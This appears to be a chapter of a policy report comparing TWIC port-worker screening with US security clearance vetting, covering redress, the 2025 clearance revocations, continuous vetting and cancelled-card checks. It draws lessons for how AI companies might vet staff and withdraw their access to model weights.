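Federal agencies rate posts by the harm their holders could do, so an official with no access to classified information can undergo the same depth of investigation as someone with a Top Secret clearance. This principle suits AI companies, because the theft of model weights could do enough harm to justify the deepest check even though the weights are not normally classified. The Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) has no such scale, so an occasional visitor to a port terminal goes through the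 same assessment as someone who works there every day.

Britain also matches the check to the post. Its Baseline Personnel Security Standard covers identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. A Counter-Terrorist Check adds a search of security service records for people who work near likely terrorist targets. Security Check, the usual level for secret material, adds a credit check. Developed Vetting, for regular access to top secret material, adds a long interview and a closer look at finances. At the lower levels officials mostly search records, as TSA does, while Developed Vetting is closer to a full American investigation.

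### One applicant in both systems

Suppose a 38-year-old engineer and US citizen applies for both a TWIC and a Top Secret clearance. Eleven years ago a court convicted her of felony fraud for lying on a loan application. She served nine months and left prison ten years ago. She owes $45,000 on credit cards. She missed eight months of payments after her husband lost his job, then began a repayment plan three months ago. Her parents and brother live in a country whose intelligence services are known to target Americans. Her brother works for a state-owned chip maker there, and she calls him every week.

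| Fact | TWIC | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud conviction | No bar, since both the seven-year and five-year periods have ended | A concern under F and J, which ten years of steady work could mitigate |
| Debts | Not considered | A concern under F, with some mitigation from the job loss and the repayment plan |
| Relatives abroad | Not considered | A serious concern under B because of the country and her brother's employer |
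| Likely result | Card issued | Refusal, or approval with conditions |

TSA's computers would flag her conviction, and an adjudicator would confirm that it was too old to count. If her record were complete and the watchlists showed nothing, TSA would issue the card.

The clearance adjudicator would have a harder case. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they mean a foreign intelligence officer could offer her money and threaten her brother's job. Her husband, children and home in the United States would count in her favour. But three months of repayments is a short record, especially for someone who once lied to a lender. An adjudicator who still had doubts would have to refuse her. A more lenient one might approve her on condition that she submit regular financial statements.

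TSA's check can also be the stricter of the two. If she had no debts and no family abroad, but her conviction was only six years old, TSA would have to treat her as disqualified for another year unless it granted a waiver. The clearance adjudicator could approve her at once, since SEAD 4 sets no minimum waiting period after an offence like hers.

The length of her sentence could also matter. If the court had given her two years and she had served 14 months, TSA could refuse her no matter how old the conviction was, because she would have spent more than 365 days in prison. The Bond Amendment would also keep her out of the most closely held programmes unless the agency granted a waiver.

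### Speed against depth

A list takes little work to apply. Even when an applicant has a conviction, the adjudicator mainly has to establish what it was and when the sentence ended. A full clearance investigation takes up the time of investigators, referees and an adjudicator, even if the applicant has nothing to hide. Waiting times are a continuing complaint. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, an industry representative objected that adjudication was taking longer and asked the government to explain why (NISPPAC, 2026).

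Lists are also predictable, so a port worker can usually work out the answer before paying the fee. The clearance guidelines are public too, and RAND advises applicants to read them all, but an applicant can't tell from them whether three months of repayments will be enough. The cut-offs that make lists predictable are also somewhat arbitrary. In 2011 GAO found that New York went back ten years when it checked hazardous materials drivers and barred people for larceny and burglary, which TSA's list omitted, so a driver could pass TSA's check and still fail New York's.

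With whole-person judgement, the result may depend on who reads the file. SEAD 4 allows an adjudicator to set aside an old crime when "so much time has elapsed" that it is unlikely to recur, so one adjudicator might accept six years while another might want ten. The wording leaves room for disagreement, but measuring how much adjudicators actually disagree would require giving several of them the same files. An AI company could run this test with invented applicants before it refuses any real ones.

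The greatest advantage of whole-person judgement is that it covers foreign recruitment, which TSA's list mostly omits. Investigators collect the facts a recruiter would exploit, such as debts and relatives within a foreign government's reach. But many honest people have debts or such relatives, and AI companies employ many researchers with family abroad. A company that applied Guideline B strictly would lose good staff and might still miss a spy who had a well-prepared story and no debts or foreign relatives.

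For most jobs at an AI company, a short list of disqualifiers is probably enough. The whole-person method makes more sense for the few people who can copy the weights or change who has access to them, because a mistake in those cases would do enough harm to justify an investigator's time. Even for those jobs, the company should apply the list first. SEAD 4 lets an agency stop an investigation once it has reliable and significant disqualifying information, and a company that did the same would avoid interviews for candidates the list had already ruled out.

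## What can a person do who has been refused?

TSA's first refusal of a port worker's card is provisional, and in the programme's early years nearly everyone who challenged a refusal won. Thousands of others never replied, so their refusals became final. People who lose a security clearance are in a weaker position, because adjudicators resolve doubts against them and US courts rarely review whether the decision was right. Since 2025, lawyers and law firms have been asking those courts to decide whether a president may withdraw clearances to punish opponents.

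### From the first letter to the courts

A refused TWIC applicant can appeal if TSA has made a mistake, or ask for a waiver if it hasn't. Part 1515 of title 49 of the federal regulations governs both:

1. TSA sends a preliminary determination of ineligibility, usually because of a criminal record or a doubt about immigration status.
2. The applicant has 60 days to appeal or ask for a waiver. After that the refusal becomes final automatically, although under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) a late applicant can still write to TSA and explain why the delay was excusable.
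3. TSA has 60 days to answer, but it can give itself more time for good cause.
4. If TSA rejects an appeal about a criminal record, its decision is a final order, which the applicant can challenge in a federal court of appeals.
5. If TSA rejects a waiver, the applicant can ask an administrative law judge (a hearing officer within the executive branch) to review the decision. eCFR's *Title 49* (2026) also lists a "TSA Final Decision Maker" at this stage. The courts come after that.

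Drivers of hazardous cargo convicted of offences such as treason cannot get a waiver from TSA, nor can port workers convicted of espionage, sedition, treason or terrorism. A murder conviction also disqualifies a person permanently unless TSA grants a waiver.

For other offences, TSA considers the circumstances of the conviction and proof of rehabilitation, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5109* (2025), a bill to help former prisoners get the card. Applicants must show that they are not a terrorism security risk. This is much easier to show than good character, which helps explain why TSA grants so many waivers.

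### Two worked cases

Daniel, a crane mechanic, has no convictions. In 2021 police arrested him on suspicion of smuggling, which is on TSA's list, but the prosecutor never brought charges and nobody told the FBI. When Daniel applies for a card, TSA finds the arrest with no recorded outcome and sends him a preliminary refusal.

Daniel should appeal, because an arrest counts against him only if the case is still open. Character references won't help, since TSA wants to know how the case ended. He asks the local court for his file, but the clerk finds nothing because no case reached the court. He needs a letter from the prosecutor's office confirming that it declined to charge him. He gets one after five weeks and mails it on day 40. TSA then has until day 100 to answer, unless it extends the deadline, and it should issue the card.

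Ana, a welder, was guilty of felony drug dealing. She was convicted in 2022 and left prison in 2023. She is barred until 2029, when seven years will have passed since her conviction. The five-year period after her release ends earlier, in 2028. An appeal would fail because TSA's record is correct.

She should ask for a waiver instead. She would be wise to send the court papers, a frank account of the offence, proof that she has completed parole and drug treatment, and a letter from an employer who knows about the conviction. If TSA grants the waiver, she can work at the port three years early. If it refuses, she can ask the administrative law judge to review the decision, or wait until 2029 and apply again without a waiver.

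Choosing between the two routes is sometimes harder. Hector Rivera, a Baltimore boilermaker, had a real conviction from 1980 for "breach of peace", and TSA refused him because of it. But the offence was a misdemeanour, and only felonies can disqualify an applicant, so he was right to appeal. He sent the court documents immediately and waited almost four months for his card.

### What happened to port workers in 2009

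Rivera's case comes from *A Scorecard on the Post-9/11 Port Worker Background Checks* (Emsellem, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2009), the most detailed study of TWIC redress. The study, written for the National Employment Law Project (NELP), combines TSA's national totals with NELP's files on more than 450 workers it had helped over two years. NELP campaigns for workers with criminal records and was representing many of the people it counted, but TSA had published no comparable data.

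By June 2009 TSA had sent almost 54,000 preliminary refusals. Workers had filed about 27,000 appeals and 4,000 waiver requests. TSA had granted 22,000 of the appeals and 2,000 of the waivers, and had rejected only 241 requests of either kind. About 7,000 were still pending. Workers won about 99 percent of the decided cases.

The success rate for waivers alone is less certain, because TSA did not say how many of the 241 rejections were of waiver requests. If all of them were, 2,000 of the 2,241 decided requests succeeded, or 89 percent, which is still high for people who admit to a disqualifying crime. Emsellem and colleagues put this worst case above 94 percent because they calculate it from every waiver request filed, including those still waiting for a decision.

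A further 13,148 workers never challenged the preliminary refusal, so TSA refused them automatically, about 55 times as many as it refused after reading their arguments. Emsellem and colleagues infer that most of these workers would have won. That inference is too strong, because people with good evidence are more likely to challenge a refusal, and some who didn't may have known they had no case or may have left the industry. But if only half of them had a good case, TSA wrongly refused more than 6,500 people for not answering a letter.

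Many of the appeals arose because state police send the FBI fingerprints when they arrest someone but often fail to report how the case ended. William Ericson, a Seattle longshoreman, applied in January 2009 and received a preliminary refusal in April because of a 2004 forgery arrest that had never led to charges. He sent proof, but in July he was still waiting. He had been out of work for six months, had spent his savings and expected to lose his home. Emsellem and colleagues recommended that TSA look for missing case outcomes itself before refusing anyone. This would take staff time, but officials who deal with the same state records office every week can probably find a document faster than an applicant can.

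Workers in NELP's files waited an average of 112 days for the preliminary refusal and 211 days in all for a card. Those whose ports began requiring the card before they had one were out of work for an average of 69 days. In about a tenth of the cases, TSA asked for more information an average of 80 days after the worker filed, although it was supposed to decide within 60. These averages may overstate the typical delay, because workers with stubborn problems are more likely to seek help. Emsellem and colleagues think the averages may understate it, because NELP's help could have sped cases up.

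Refusals and delays affected racial groups unevenly. In a sample of about 300 workers, African Americans filed 54 percent of the waiver requests and 41 percent of the criminal record appeals, but made up only 14 percent of port workers. Latinos filed 29 percent of those appeals, nearly twice their share of the workforce. Most of the challenges involved drug offences, and Emsellem and colleagues attribute the high refusal rate among African Americans mainly to the surge in drug arrests and convictions since the "War on Drugs" began. The comparison with the workforce is imprecise because the workforce data excluded small firms and so missed many truck drivers, who are often immigrants.

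White workers waited an average of 180 days for their cards, African Americans 200 and Latinos 243. Emsellem and colleagues suggest that poor outreach and a lack of interpreters may explain the difference. The type of case probably mattered too. More than 40 percent of NELP's cases concerned immigration or citizenship, and enrolment staff sometimes failed to collect the documents that would have settled them. Hector Arana, an Oakland truck driver originally from El Salvador, said an agent told him that he didn't need to hand over his green card. He submitted it to TSA in May 2009 but then received a preliminary refusal, and he still had no TWIC in July.

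The study shows that a right of appeal can correct most of a programme's mistakes and still leave people without work for months. A programme that screens current staff could avoid much of this harm by letting them keep working until it decides their appeal, unless the suspected problem is serious enough to justify removing them at once.

### Newer figures and the TWICE Act

H.R. 5109 contains more recent figures, based on a sample that TSA verified. About 98 percent of all applicants eventually receive a card, and an appeal or waiver may take up to 90 days. But about 62 percent of applicants "do not respond to redress", which presumably means they receive a preliminary refusal and never challenge it.

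In 2009 the equivalent share was about 30 percent, counting only workers who had filed a challenge or run out of time. The two measures may not match exactly, but the problem clearly persists. One possible reason for the increase is that many applicants in 2009 already had port jobs to lose and unions to help them, while a new applicant today may simply take another job.

If people who don't reply get no card, the 98 and 62 percent figures imply that TSA sends a preliminary refusal to roughly 3 percent of applicants, and that most of the people it finally refuses never replied. TSA expects 290,000 new enrolments each year, and 2 percent of that is about 5,800 people.

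The bill, which supporters call the TWIC Efficiency (TWICE) Act, would give TSA a year to write guidelines for helping prisoners prepare applications before release and helping applicants with appeals and waivers. TSA does not currently accept applications from people in custody, so a prisoner with a job offer at a port starts waiting for a decision only after release. The Center for Employment Opportunities, which supports the bill, calls the appeal process opaque and complicated, even though most appeals succeed. The bill would not shorten the list of offences, set a deadline for TSA's decisions, or provide new money.

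Representative Troy Carter, a Louisiana Democrat, introduced an almost identical version of the TWICE Act in 2024, and Congress took no action on it. When he tried again in 2025, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicted that some Republicans would oppose the bill as soft on crime, but the House Committee on Homeland Security approved it by 30 votes to none on 24 June 2026 (*Committee Action*, 2026). The House passed ten of the committee's bills less than three weeks later, but the committee's *House Passes 10 Homeland Security Bills to Modernize TSA* (2026) does not list the TWICE Act among them.

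### Clearances and secret evidence

An agency that intends to refuse or revoke a clearance normally sends the applicant a statement of reasons explaining its concerns. The applicant can answer in writing, and an employee of a defence contractor can usually ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The procedure resembles a TWIC appeal, but the applicant has to do more to win. Daniel only had to prove how his case ended. The engineer in the previous section, who had debts and a brother working for a foreign state-owned chip maker, would have to remove the adjudicator's doubts about what she might do in future. She could show a few more months of repayments, but she could not prove that a foreign intelligence service will never threaten her brother.

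All of these procedures work badly when the government keeps its evidence secret, and it will not show classified intelligence to someone it suspects. TWIC applicants can face this problem too if they are refused because of "other analyses", a category that has a separate appeal under part 1515 and would include a match with a terrorist watchlist.

Suppose an informant tells the authorities that Daniel met a smuggler in Houston on 3 May. If Daniel knew the date, he could produce a timesheet showing that he was at work in Seattle. If he knew who the informant was, he might be able to show that the informant owes him money. If TSA tells him only that he may pose a threat, he can only send a general denial, which a guilty person would send too.

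The government has a good reason for secrecy, since the date alone might identify the informant. A judge who reads the secret file can check whether it supports the refusal, but the judge doesn't know where Daniel was on 3 May and can't ask him without revealing the date. An unclassified summary helps if it contains enough detail for him to answer, but the details that would help him most are often the ones that would expose the source. An AI company that removed an employee because of a confidential tip from an intelligence agency would put that employee in the same position.

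### What courts will review

The leading case on clearances is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had denied a clearance to a civilian employee and removed him from a job that required one. He turned to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The Supreme Court held that the board could review the removal but could not decide whether he should have had the clearance, because Congress had not clearly authorised it to do so. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* explains that the Court saw a clearance decision as a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and held that such predictions depend on expertise that belongs to the executive branch.

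Lower courts have applied *Egan* to claims of discrimination. Nathan Mowery alleged that the CIA had stopped processing him for a post because of his religion. The CIA had stopped after a psychological evaluation and said that this was not a formal clearance denial. In 2022 a federal appeals court still dismissed his case, without deciding whether the CIA had treated him fairly. The evaluation had judged whether he could be trusted with secrets, and the court could not rule on his claim without reviewing that judgement.

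Even under *Egan*, courts can hear a clearance holder's claim against an agency if they can decide it without second-guessing the security judgement, and they can sometimes enforce procedures. In 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld an order that intelligence officers fired over diversity-related assignments must be allowed to appeal, as reported in Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. That case concerned dismissals, and one judge on the panel disagreed.

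### The clearances withdrawn in 2025

Adjudicators can refuse anyone they doubt, and courts seldom look at their reasons, so a government could use clearances to punish people who criticise or oppose it. Many lawyers, officials and engineers would lose work if they lost their clearance.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of a list of people. ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) reports that the list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, Liz Cheney and "any other member" of Biden's family. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers, was also on it. Other orders suspended the clearances of lawyers at prominent firms, ended the firms' government contracts and barred their staff from federal buildings. According to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm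 executive orders*, the order against Jenner & Block mentioned that the firm was "thrilled" to rehire a prosecutor who had investigated Trump, and the order against Perkins Coie cited its work for Clinton's 2016 campaign. A lawyer's choice of clients or colleagues is not a concern under any of the 13 guidelines that adjudicators are supposed to apply.

Four firms sued, and district judges in Washington blocked the orders against all of them. Howell (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, the ruling for Perkins Coie, wrote that no American president had issued such orders before. Other firms settled in advance, and Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026) reports that they promised hundreds of millions of dollars of free legal work for causes the administration supports. The administration therefore gained a good deal from the threat,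 even though the firms that sued won in district court.

Zaid also won a preliminary injunction, issued by Judge Amir Ali in December 2025, that restored his clearance. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the judge ruled that the government had publicly accused Zaid of disloyalty without giving him any process, and that the revocation had interfered with his clients' right to the lawyer of their choice. The government may still revoke his clearance for other reasons through normal agency procedures (Associated Press, 2025).

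The government appealed, arguing that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to secrets to the executive branch and that judges had no authority to restore clearances. A three-judge panel in Washington heard the Zaid and law firm cases on the same day in May 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represents a Republican. The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, agreed that courts could not review this and named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the remedies. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that he gave the same answer about revoking a clearance over someone's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

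This position is closer to existing law than it sounds, since Mowery could not get a court to hear his claim of religious discrimination either. It also has a practical argument behind it, because if a judge wrongly restores a clearance and the holder leaks secrets, no later ruling can undo the leak. But two of Kambli's three remedies offer little to an individual, because neither voters nor senators are likely to remove a president over one lawyer's clearance. Legislation is the most realistic of the three, and *Egan* left room for Congress to authorise review.

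Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, argued that the case falls outside *Egan* because nobody had assessed Zaid. Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* quotes him as saying there had been "no notice", "no investigation" and "no possibility of appeal". The president had announced the result first and told the agencies to carry it out. This is the better argument, because *Egan* protects a prediction about whether someone will keep secrets, and a court can see that no one made such a prediction without making one itself. In Mowery's case, by contrast, the court had an evaluation to defer to.

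But winning on this ground might not protect the next critic for long. A president who wanted to punish someone could have an agency open a file, find a debt or a foreign friend, and cite it in a statement of reasons. Under *Egan*, a court would then probably decline to review the agency's security judgement. Fair procedure would still slow retaliation and force officials to put their reasons in writing, which gives honest adjudicators a chance to object.

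Paul Clement, who represented the four firms at the May hearing, thinks the government could take its case against them to the Supreme Court, particularly if the appeal judges disagree with one another (Simson, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, 2026). In August 2026 Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, announced that he would also go to court, to recover his own clearance (Associated Press, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*, 2026).

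## How do programmes recheck people and withdraw access?

Adjudicators can judge only what they know about a person at the time, and a cleared engineer may run up debts, get arrested or start taking money from a foreign government years later. US agencies have largely replaced periodic reinvestigations with automated record checks that run all year. Finding a problem sooner achieves little if the person can still get in afterwards. Most regulated US port facilities, for example, are not required to check whether TSA has cancelled a worker's card.

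### What a fixed interval misses

Reinvestigations traditionally took place every five to ten years, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, cites a 2017 guide that listed intervals of ten years for a Secret clearance and six for Top Secret, and notes that the government had lengthened both intervals because of a backlog.

If problems are equally likely to start at any point between checks *T* years apart, the next check comes *T*/2 years later on average. That is five years for a Secret clearance and three for Top Secret. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier in high-risk positions and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025. The three-year estimate matches this calculation, but the seven-year estimate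 exceeds the expected five, perhaps because many reinvestigations were overdue. Both estimates deserve some caution because DCSA is assessing the benefit of its own service.

A late check can also miss a problem that has since ended. An employee who sells secrets in year two to pay off his debts may have better finances in year ten than when he was hired.

### From a record feed to a decision

Suppose police in Nevada arrest a cleared engineer from Virginia for drink-driving. They send his fingerprints to the FBI, which still has the prints from his clearance investigation. The FBI's Rap Back service (short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back) matches the two sets, even if he gave the police a false name, and notifies DCSA.

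Rap Back is one of several feeds. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* also lists terrorism and financial databases, credit records, foreign travel and public records. When a feed produces an alert, DCSA staff first check whether it is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators decide whether the engineer keeps his clearance. They may work with him on the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. A DCSA official told ClearanceJobs that an alert does not automatically mean that someone loses their job, and that it often doesn't need a full investigation.

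Some people work for more than one agency, such as a military reservist with a civilian government job. Under the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued jointly by the national intelligence and federal personnel offices (ODNI and OPM), one agency takes the lead for each of these people and must tell the others about any alert. Agencies must act immediately on an alert that suggests an imminent and serious threat.

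Not every feed covers everyone enrolled in continuous vetting. DCSA (2026) did not plan to start extending Rap Back to contractors' staff in general until 1 April 2026, beginning with people whose fingerprints it had collected since May 2018. People whose prints the FBI has held since 2010 would come next. People with no prints on file would come last, and their employers may have to pay for fingerprinting.

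Rap Back also depends on police submitting fingerprints. State records still have the gaps that delayed port workers, so an adjudicator may learn of an arrest at once but struggle to find out whether it led to a conviction. More seriously, the feeds contain only what somebody has recorded, so they hold no trace of a foreign intelligence officer's meetings with a recruit in a park or payments in cash.

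### How far the US reform has got

The US government is expanding continuous vetting through a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which began in 2018. By December 2024, DCSA had enrolled about four million clearance holders, its director told Government Executive (2025). The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 gives the latest coverage:

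| Group | Enrolled by June 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| National security positions | All, according to the council | Met |
| Public trust positions with no national security role | 54 percent | September 2025, now missed |
| Low-risk positions | Not yet started | Service available by September 2027 |
| Everyone the government vets | 78 percent | Full enrolment by September 2028 |

The council rates its progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. GAO's *Federal Workforce* reports that in January 2025 the council still said public trust enrolment was on track for that October. The 54 percent may soon rise even without new enrolments, because agencies are recounting their public trust staff after job cuts and the council expects a smaller total.

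Agencies have meanwhile given up the old method, periodic reinvestigations. They scheduled 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 and 73 in the second quarter of 2026, and DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June, with a few exceptions. Public trust staff whom their agency has not yet enrolled may therefore go without either kind of recheck for a while.

In late 2025, continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people each quarter. At that rate, 100 people would generate about 45 alerts over the ten years between reinvestigations. Some people would account for several alerts, and many alerts would be minor, but under the old system investigators would not have seen most of this information for years.

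New actionable alerts fell from about 125,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to about 50,000 in the fourth, according to Jones, who measured the bars of an official chart that prints no figures. The council has not explained the fall. It may have happened because the first search on a newly enrolled person finds everything that has accumulated since their last investigation, so alerts rise when many people enrol and then drop. Public trust enrolment rose from 10 to 27 percent in the quarter when alerts peaked, which fits this explanation, but alerts had already passed 100,000 in the previous quarter.

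The investigators who handle new applicants also investigate alerts. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000, or by about 1,400 a week, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The queue arithmetic from port workers' enrolment applies here, except that the people whose cases are waiting already have access.

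The Department of Homeland Security told a meeting of NISPPAC, the industrial security committee, that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter and taken an average of 13 days to review them. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the department classed 92 percent as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent as high. The department probably counts raw matches that DCSA would filter out, since its total is several times DCSA's. Even so, 2 percent is about 10,000 high-risk alerts, which reviewers have to find among about 490,000 others.

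At the same meeting, in September 2026, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH said unresolved alerts had stopped employees from moving to new positions. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have no reliable timeline for when DCSA will resolve an alert. DCSA said it had trouble reaching some people, including those who had changed employers. Contractors want DCSA to involve the company's security officer earlier, since that officer usually knows where the employee is. This would speed up many cases, but it would also tell an employer about an alert that might be a mistake.

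### Why anyone would report themselves

Cleared staff must also report certain events in their lives to their security office, including foreign contacts, foreign travel and serious debts. Jones notes that these duties continue alongside continuous vetting. They cover facts that no database contains, such as a new friend who works for a foreign ministry. The employee usually knows these facts first, but colleagues may notice some of them, which is one reason nuclear plants require behavioural observation.

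Suppose an employee expects that reporting something about herself would do her harm *r*, and that being caught concealing it would do her harm *c*. If the chance of discovery is *p*, she has a selfish reason to report only when *r* is less than *p* × *c*. Continuous vetting raises *p* for arrests and unpaid debts. For a foreign friendship, *p* may still be only one in ten, so being caught would have to harm her more than ten times as much as reporting would. Many people report out of loyalty or habit, but a programme shouldn't rely on this when the report could end a career.

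Heavier penalties for concealment raise *c*, but lowering *r* is probably more useful because it also helps people who hide problems out of fear rather than calculation. A DCSA official quoted in Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for non sensitive federal workforce* said "we want to work with people" who have debts, since anyone can get an unexpected medical bill. A commentary in Government Executive's *Continuous vetting identifies risks earlier, and is getting ready to roll out* (2023) advises employees to report problems early and get help.

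That advice is sound only if the programme resolves honest reports quickly. If reporting a debt opens a case that blocks a transfer for six months, colleagues will notice and keep quiet about their own debts. A programme that resolves cases slowly therefore loses information as well as staff time.

DCSA can partly measure compliance with reporting rules, because it separates alerts about events that were already reported from alerts about events it didn't know about. The share already reported gives a rough compliance rate for arrests, debts and other events that leave records. The rate is probably lower for foreign contacts, which seldom leave records. An AI company that ran record checks on its staff could track the same share.

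### From TSA's decision to the gate

TSA also rechecks port workers for as long as their cards are valid. If a recheck finds a disqualifying fact and the worker doesn't successfully challenge it, TSA puts the card on its Canceled Card List, along with cards reported lost or stolen. TSA updates the list daily and publishes it online.

The worker still has the card, however, and it looks the same as before, so the guard at the gate has to check the list to know that TSA has cancelled it. An electronic reader does this automatically. It also confirms that TSA issued the card, the card has not expired and the holder's fingerprint matches. Without a reader, a guard can look up the card's eight-digit number in a spreadsheet or scan its barcode with a free TSA app called ADVISR.

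GAO found in its July 2026 audit that these alternatives get little use. The Coast Guard regulates about 3,400 port facilities, but only those required to have readers must check the list. At present these are the terminals that receive ships certified to carry 1,000 or more passengers, which in practice means cruise terminals. GAO interviewed officials from ten port security committees, and none reported using the app. One committee said that guards often ignore the spreadsheet, and another said that a facility without a linked reader would not know if TSA had revoked an employee's card. The ten committees are not a representative sample, but the officials had little reason to exaggerate their own ports' weaknesses.

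Looking up every card number at the gate is impractical, since at 20 seconds each, a guard would need nearly three hours to check 500 workers. A facility could instead use a simple spreadsheet formula to compare its regular staff's card numbers with the published list once a day. This would catch a regular employee whose card has been revoked, but not a truck driver who arrives unannounced.

A worker whose card has been cancelled can still get in with someone else's if guards check the card against the list but don't check who is holding it. Officials told GAO about one who got in with his father's card. The father's card was probably still valid, so its number would not have been on the list. A fingerprint reader would have stopped the son, and a guard who looked carefully at the photograph might have too.

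### The inspectors lose their readers

Coast Guard inspectors used to check cards with handheld readers. In July 2024 a technical problem led TSA to move its list of cancelled cards to a new server address, and readers that relied on the old address needed an update. TSA says it had warned the Coast Guard in January, but port operators and other users told GAO they never received the notice. The change made the Coast Guard's readers obsolete, and its inspectors began checking cards by eye, which lets them see the photograph and expiry date but not whether a card has been cancelled.

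They were still doing so in May 2026. The Coast Guard signed a $1.4 million contract for 250 new readers in September 2025, but ended it after a protest over the award and a lapse in government funding. TSA inspectors use a reader that plugs into a phone, but it doesn't fit the newer phones TSA is giving them. At one port, operators spent $500,000 replacing more than 100 readers because of the server change.

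The Coast Guard nevertheless reports that at least 99 percent of facilities comply with the card rules. It counts a facility as compliant unless the facility has received a notice of violation or a civil penalty. In fiscal years 2019 to 2024, inspectors recorded 83 violations related to the card, or about 14 a year. There are 3,400 facilities, so the Coast Guard would miss its 99 percent target only if more than 34 had violations in one year.

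Inspectors also recorded 888 deficiencies, which are classed as less serious failures and don't affect the measure. Inspectors have some discretion over what counts as a deficiency. For example, an inspector who finds a worker without a card may allow 15 minutes to fetch it and record only a deficiency. But some deficiencies are serious. In 129 cases, access control failed, for example because someone without a card was allowed to enter a secure area unescorted.

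Even if every violation and deficiency had occurred at a different facility, average annual compliance would have been about 95 percent. Counting deficiencies, as GAO recommends, would therefore make the measure more accurate, but compliance would still look high. A larger problem is that the measure hardly captures the use of cancelled cards. Most facilities are not required to check the list of cancelled cards, and since 2024 Coast Guard inspectors have had no card readers to find workers who enter those facilities with cancelled cards, which could even have raised the compliance figure.

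### Seventeen years of reader rules

Congress ordered rules on card readers in 2006, and the Coast Guard published its first proposal in 2009. Its final rule, in 2016, was meant to take effect in 2018, but enforcement at cruise terminals began only in 2022. The Coast Guard has delayed the requirement until May 2029 for facilities that handle dangerous cargo in bulk, such as chlorine.

Port operators have reasonable objections to the readers. Officials from eight of the ten committees complained about cost, and one committee said smaller facilities could not spend a quarter of their security budget on readers. Some readers fail on workers whose fingertips are dirty or damaged by chemicals, and queues at the gate delay cargo. GAO found in 2013 that the results of the government's reader trial were unreliable.

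The Coast Guard also has trouble deciding which facilities count as high risk. RAND found in 2022 that many facilities classed as free of dangerous cargo had elsewhere reported having it. The Coast Guard hoped to borrow a risk model from a federal chemical security programme, but the programme's legal authority expired in 2023. As of April 2026, the Coast Guard had no detailed plan or timetable for settling the question.

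These difficulties explain the delay in requiring fingerprint readers better than they explain why no one is required to check the list. Coast Guard officials say they would need a new regulation to require checks. GAO replies that they could at least recommend checks in the meantime, which would cost little.

GAO made seven recommendations, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed with all of them. GAO said TSA should adopt a communication plan so that operators hear about changes before their card readers stop working. It said the Coast Guard should share data on violations and deficiencies with its inspectors, include deficiencies in its compliance measure, find a way to keep people with cancelled cards out of secure areas, and plan how it will finish the reader rules. The other two recommendations were that each agency coordinate its reader purchases with the other.

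### Closing logins, keys and sessions

When an engineer logs in to a computer system, it often gives her browser a session token, a piece of data showing that she has proved who she is. Some systems accept any genuine, unexpired token without checking whether her employer has since withdrawn her access. She can then still get in, just as she could with a cancelled card if the guard checked only the photograph and the date.

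After an AI company withdraws an engineer's approval and disables her badge and main account, she may still be able to copy the model weights. A session she opened earlier on the training cluster may keep running for hours. She may also have created a key that lets a program fetch model files without a login, or remember a password that her team shares. Withdrawing her approval therefore protects the weights only once the company has closed every login, key and session that relied on it.

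To withdraw access quickly, the company needs to record everything each person can use before anyone has to leave in a hurry. It should ban shared passwords, because changing one disrupts a whole team, so people put it off. It should also tie each login to a physical key or fingerprint, because a borrowed password lets someone use a colleague's access.

To withdraw access, a company can have its systems check a central list at every request, or issue tokens that expire quickly. If it withdraws access at a random moment, a credential has on average half its life left, which is two and a half years for a five-year port card and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Short-lived tokens are safer when nobody can be sure that every system checks the list, but a central check can stop someone at once, so a company should use both for model weights.

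A central list can fail, as TSA's did for many users in July 2024. The Coast Guard switched to a weaker check because ships still had to load. A company can usually refuse access to the weights until the list is working again, but it would need a tested emergency procedure for models that customers are using.

Staff who leave need the same treatment as people whose approval has been withdrawn. ODNI and OPM require agencies to stop continuous vetting when someone no longer works for the government. This is fair to the person, but any account the agency forgets to close then belongs to someone nobody is checking. An hour after each departure, a security team could try the person's old account, keys and sessions and count how many still work.

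## How does screening work where private employers run it?

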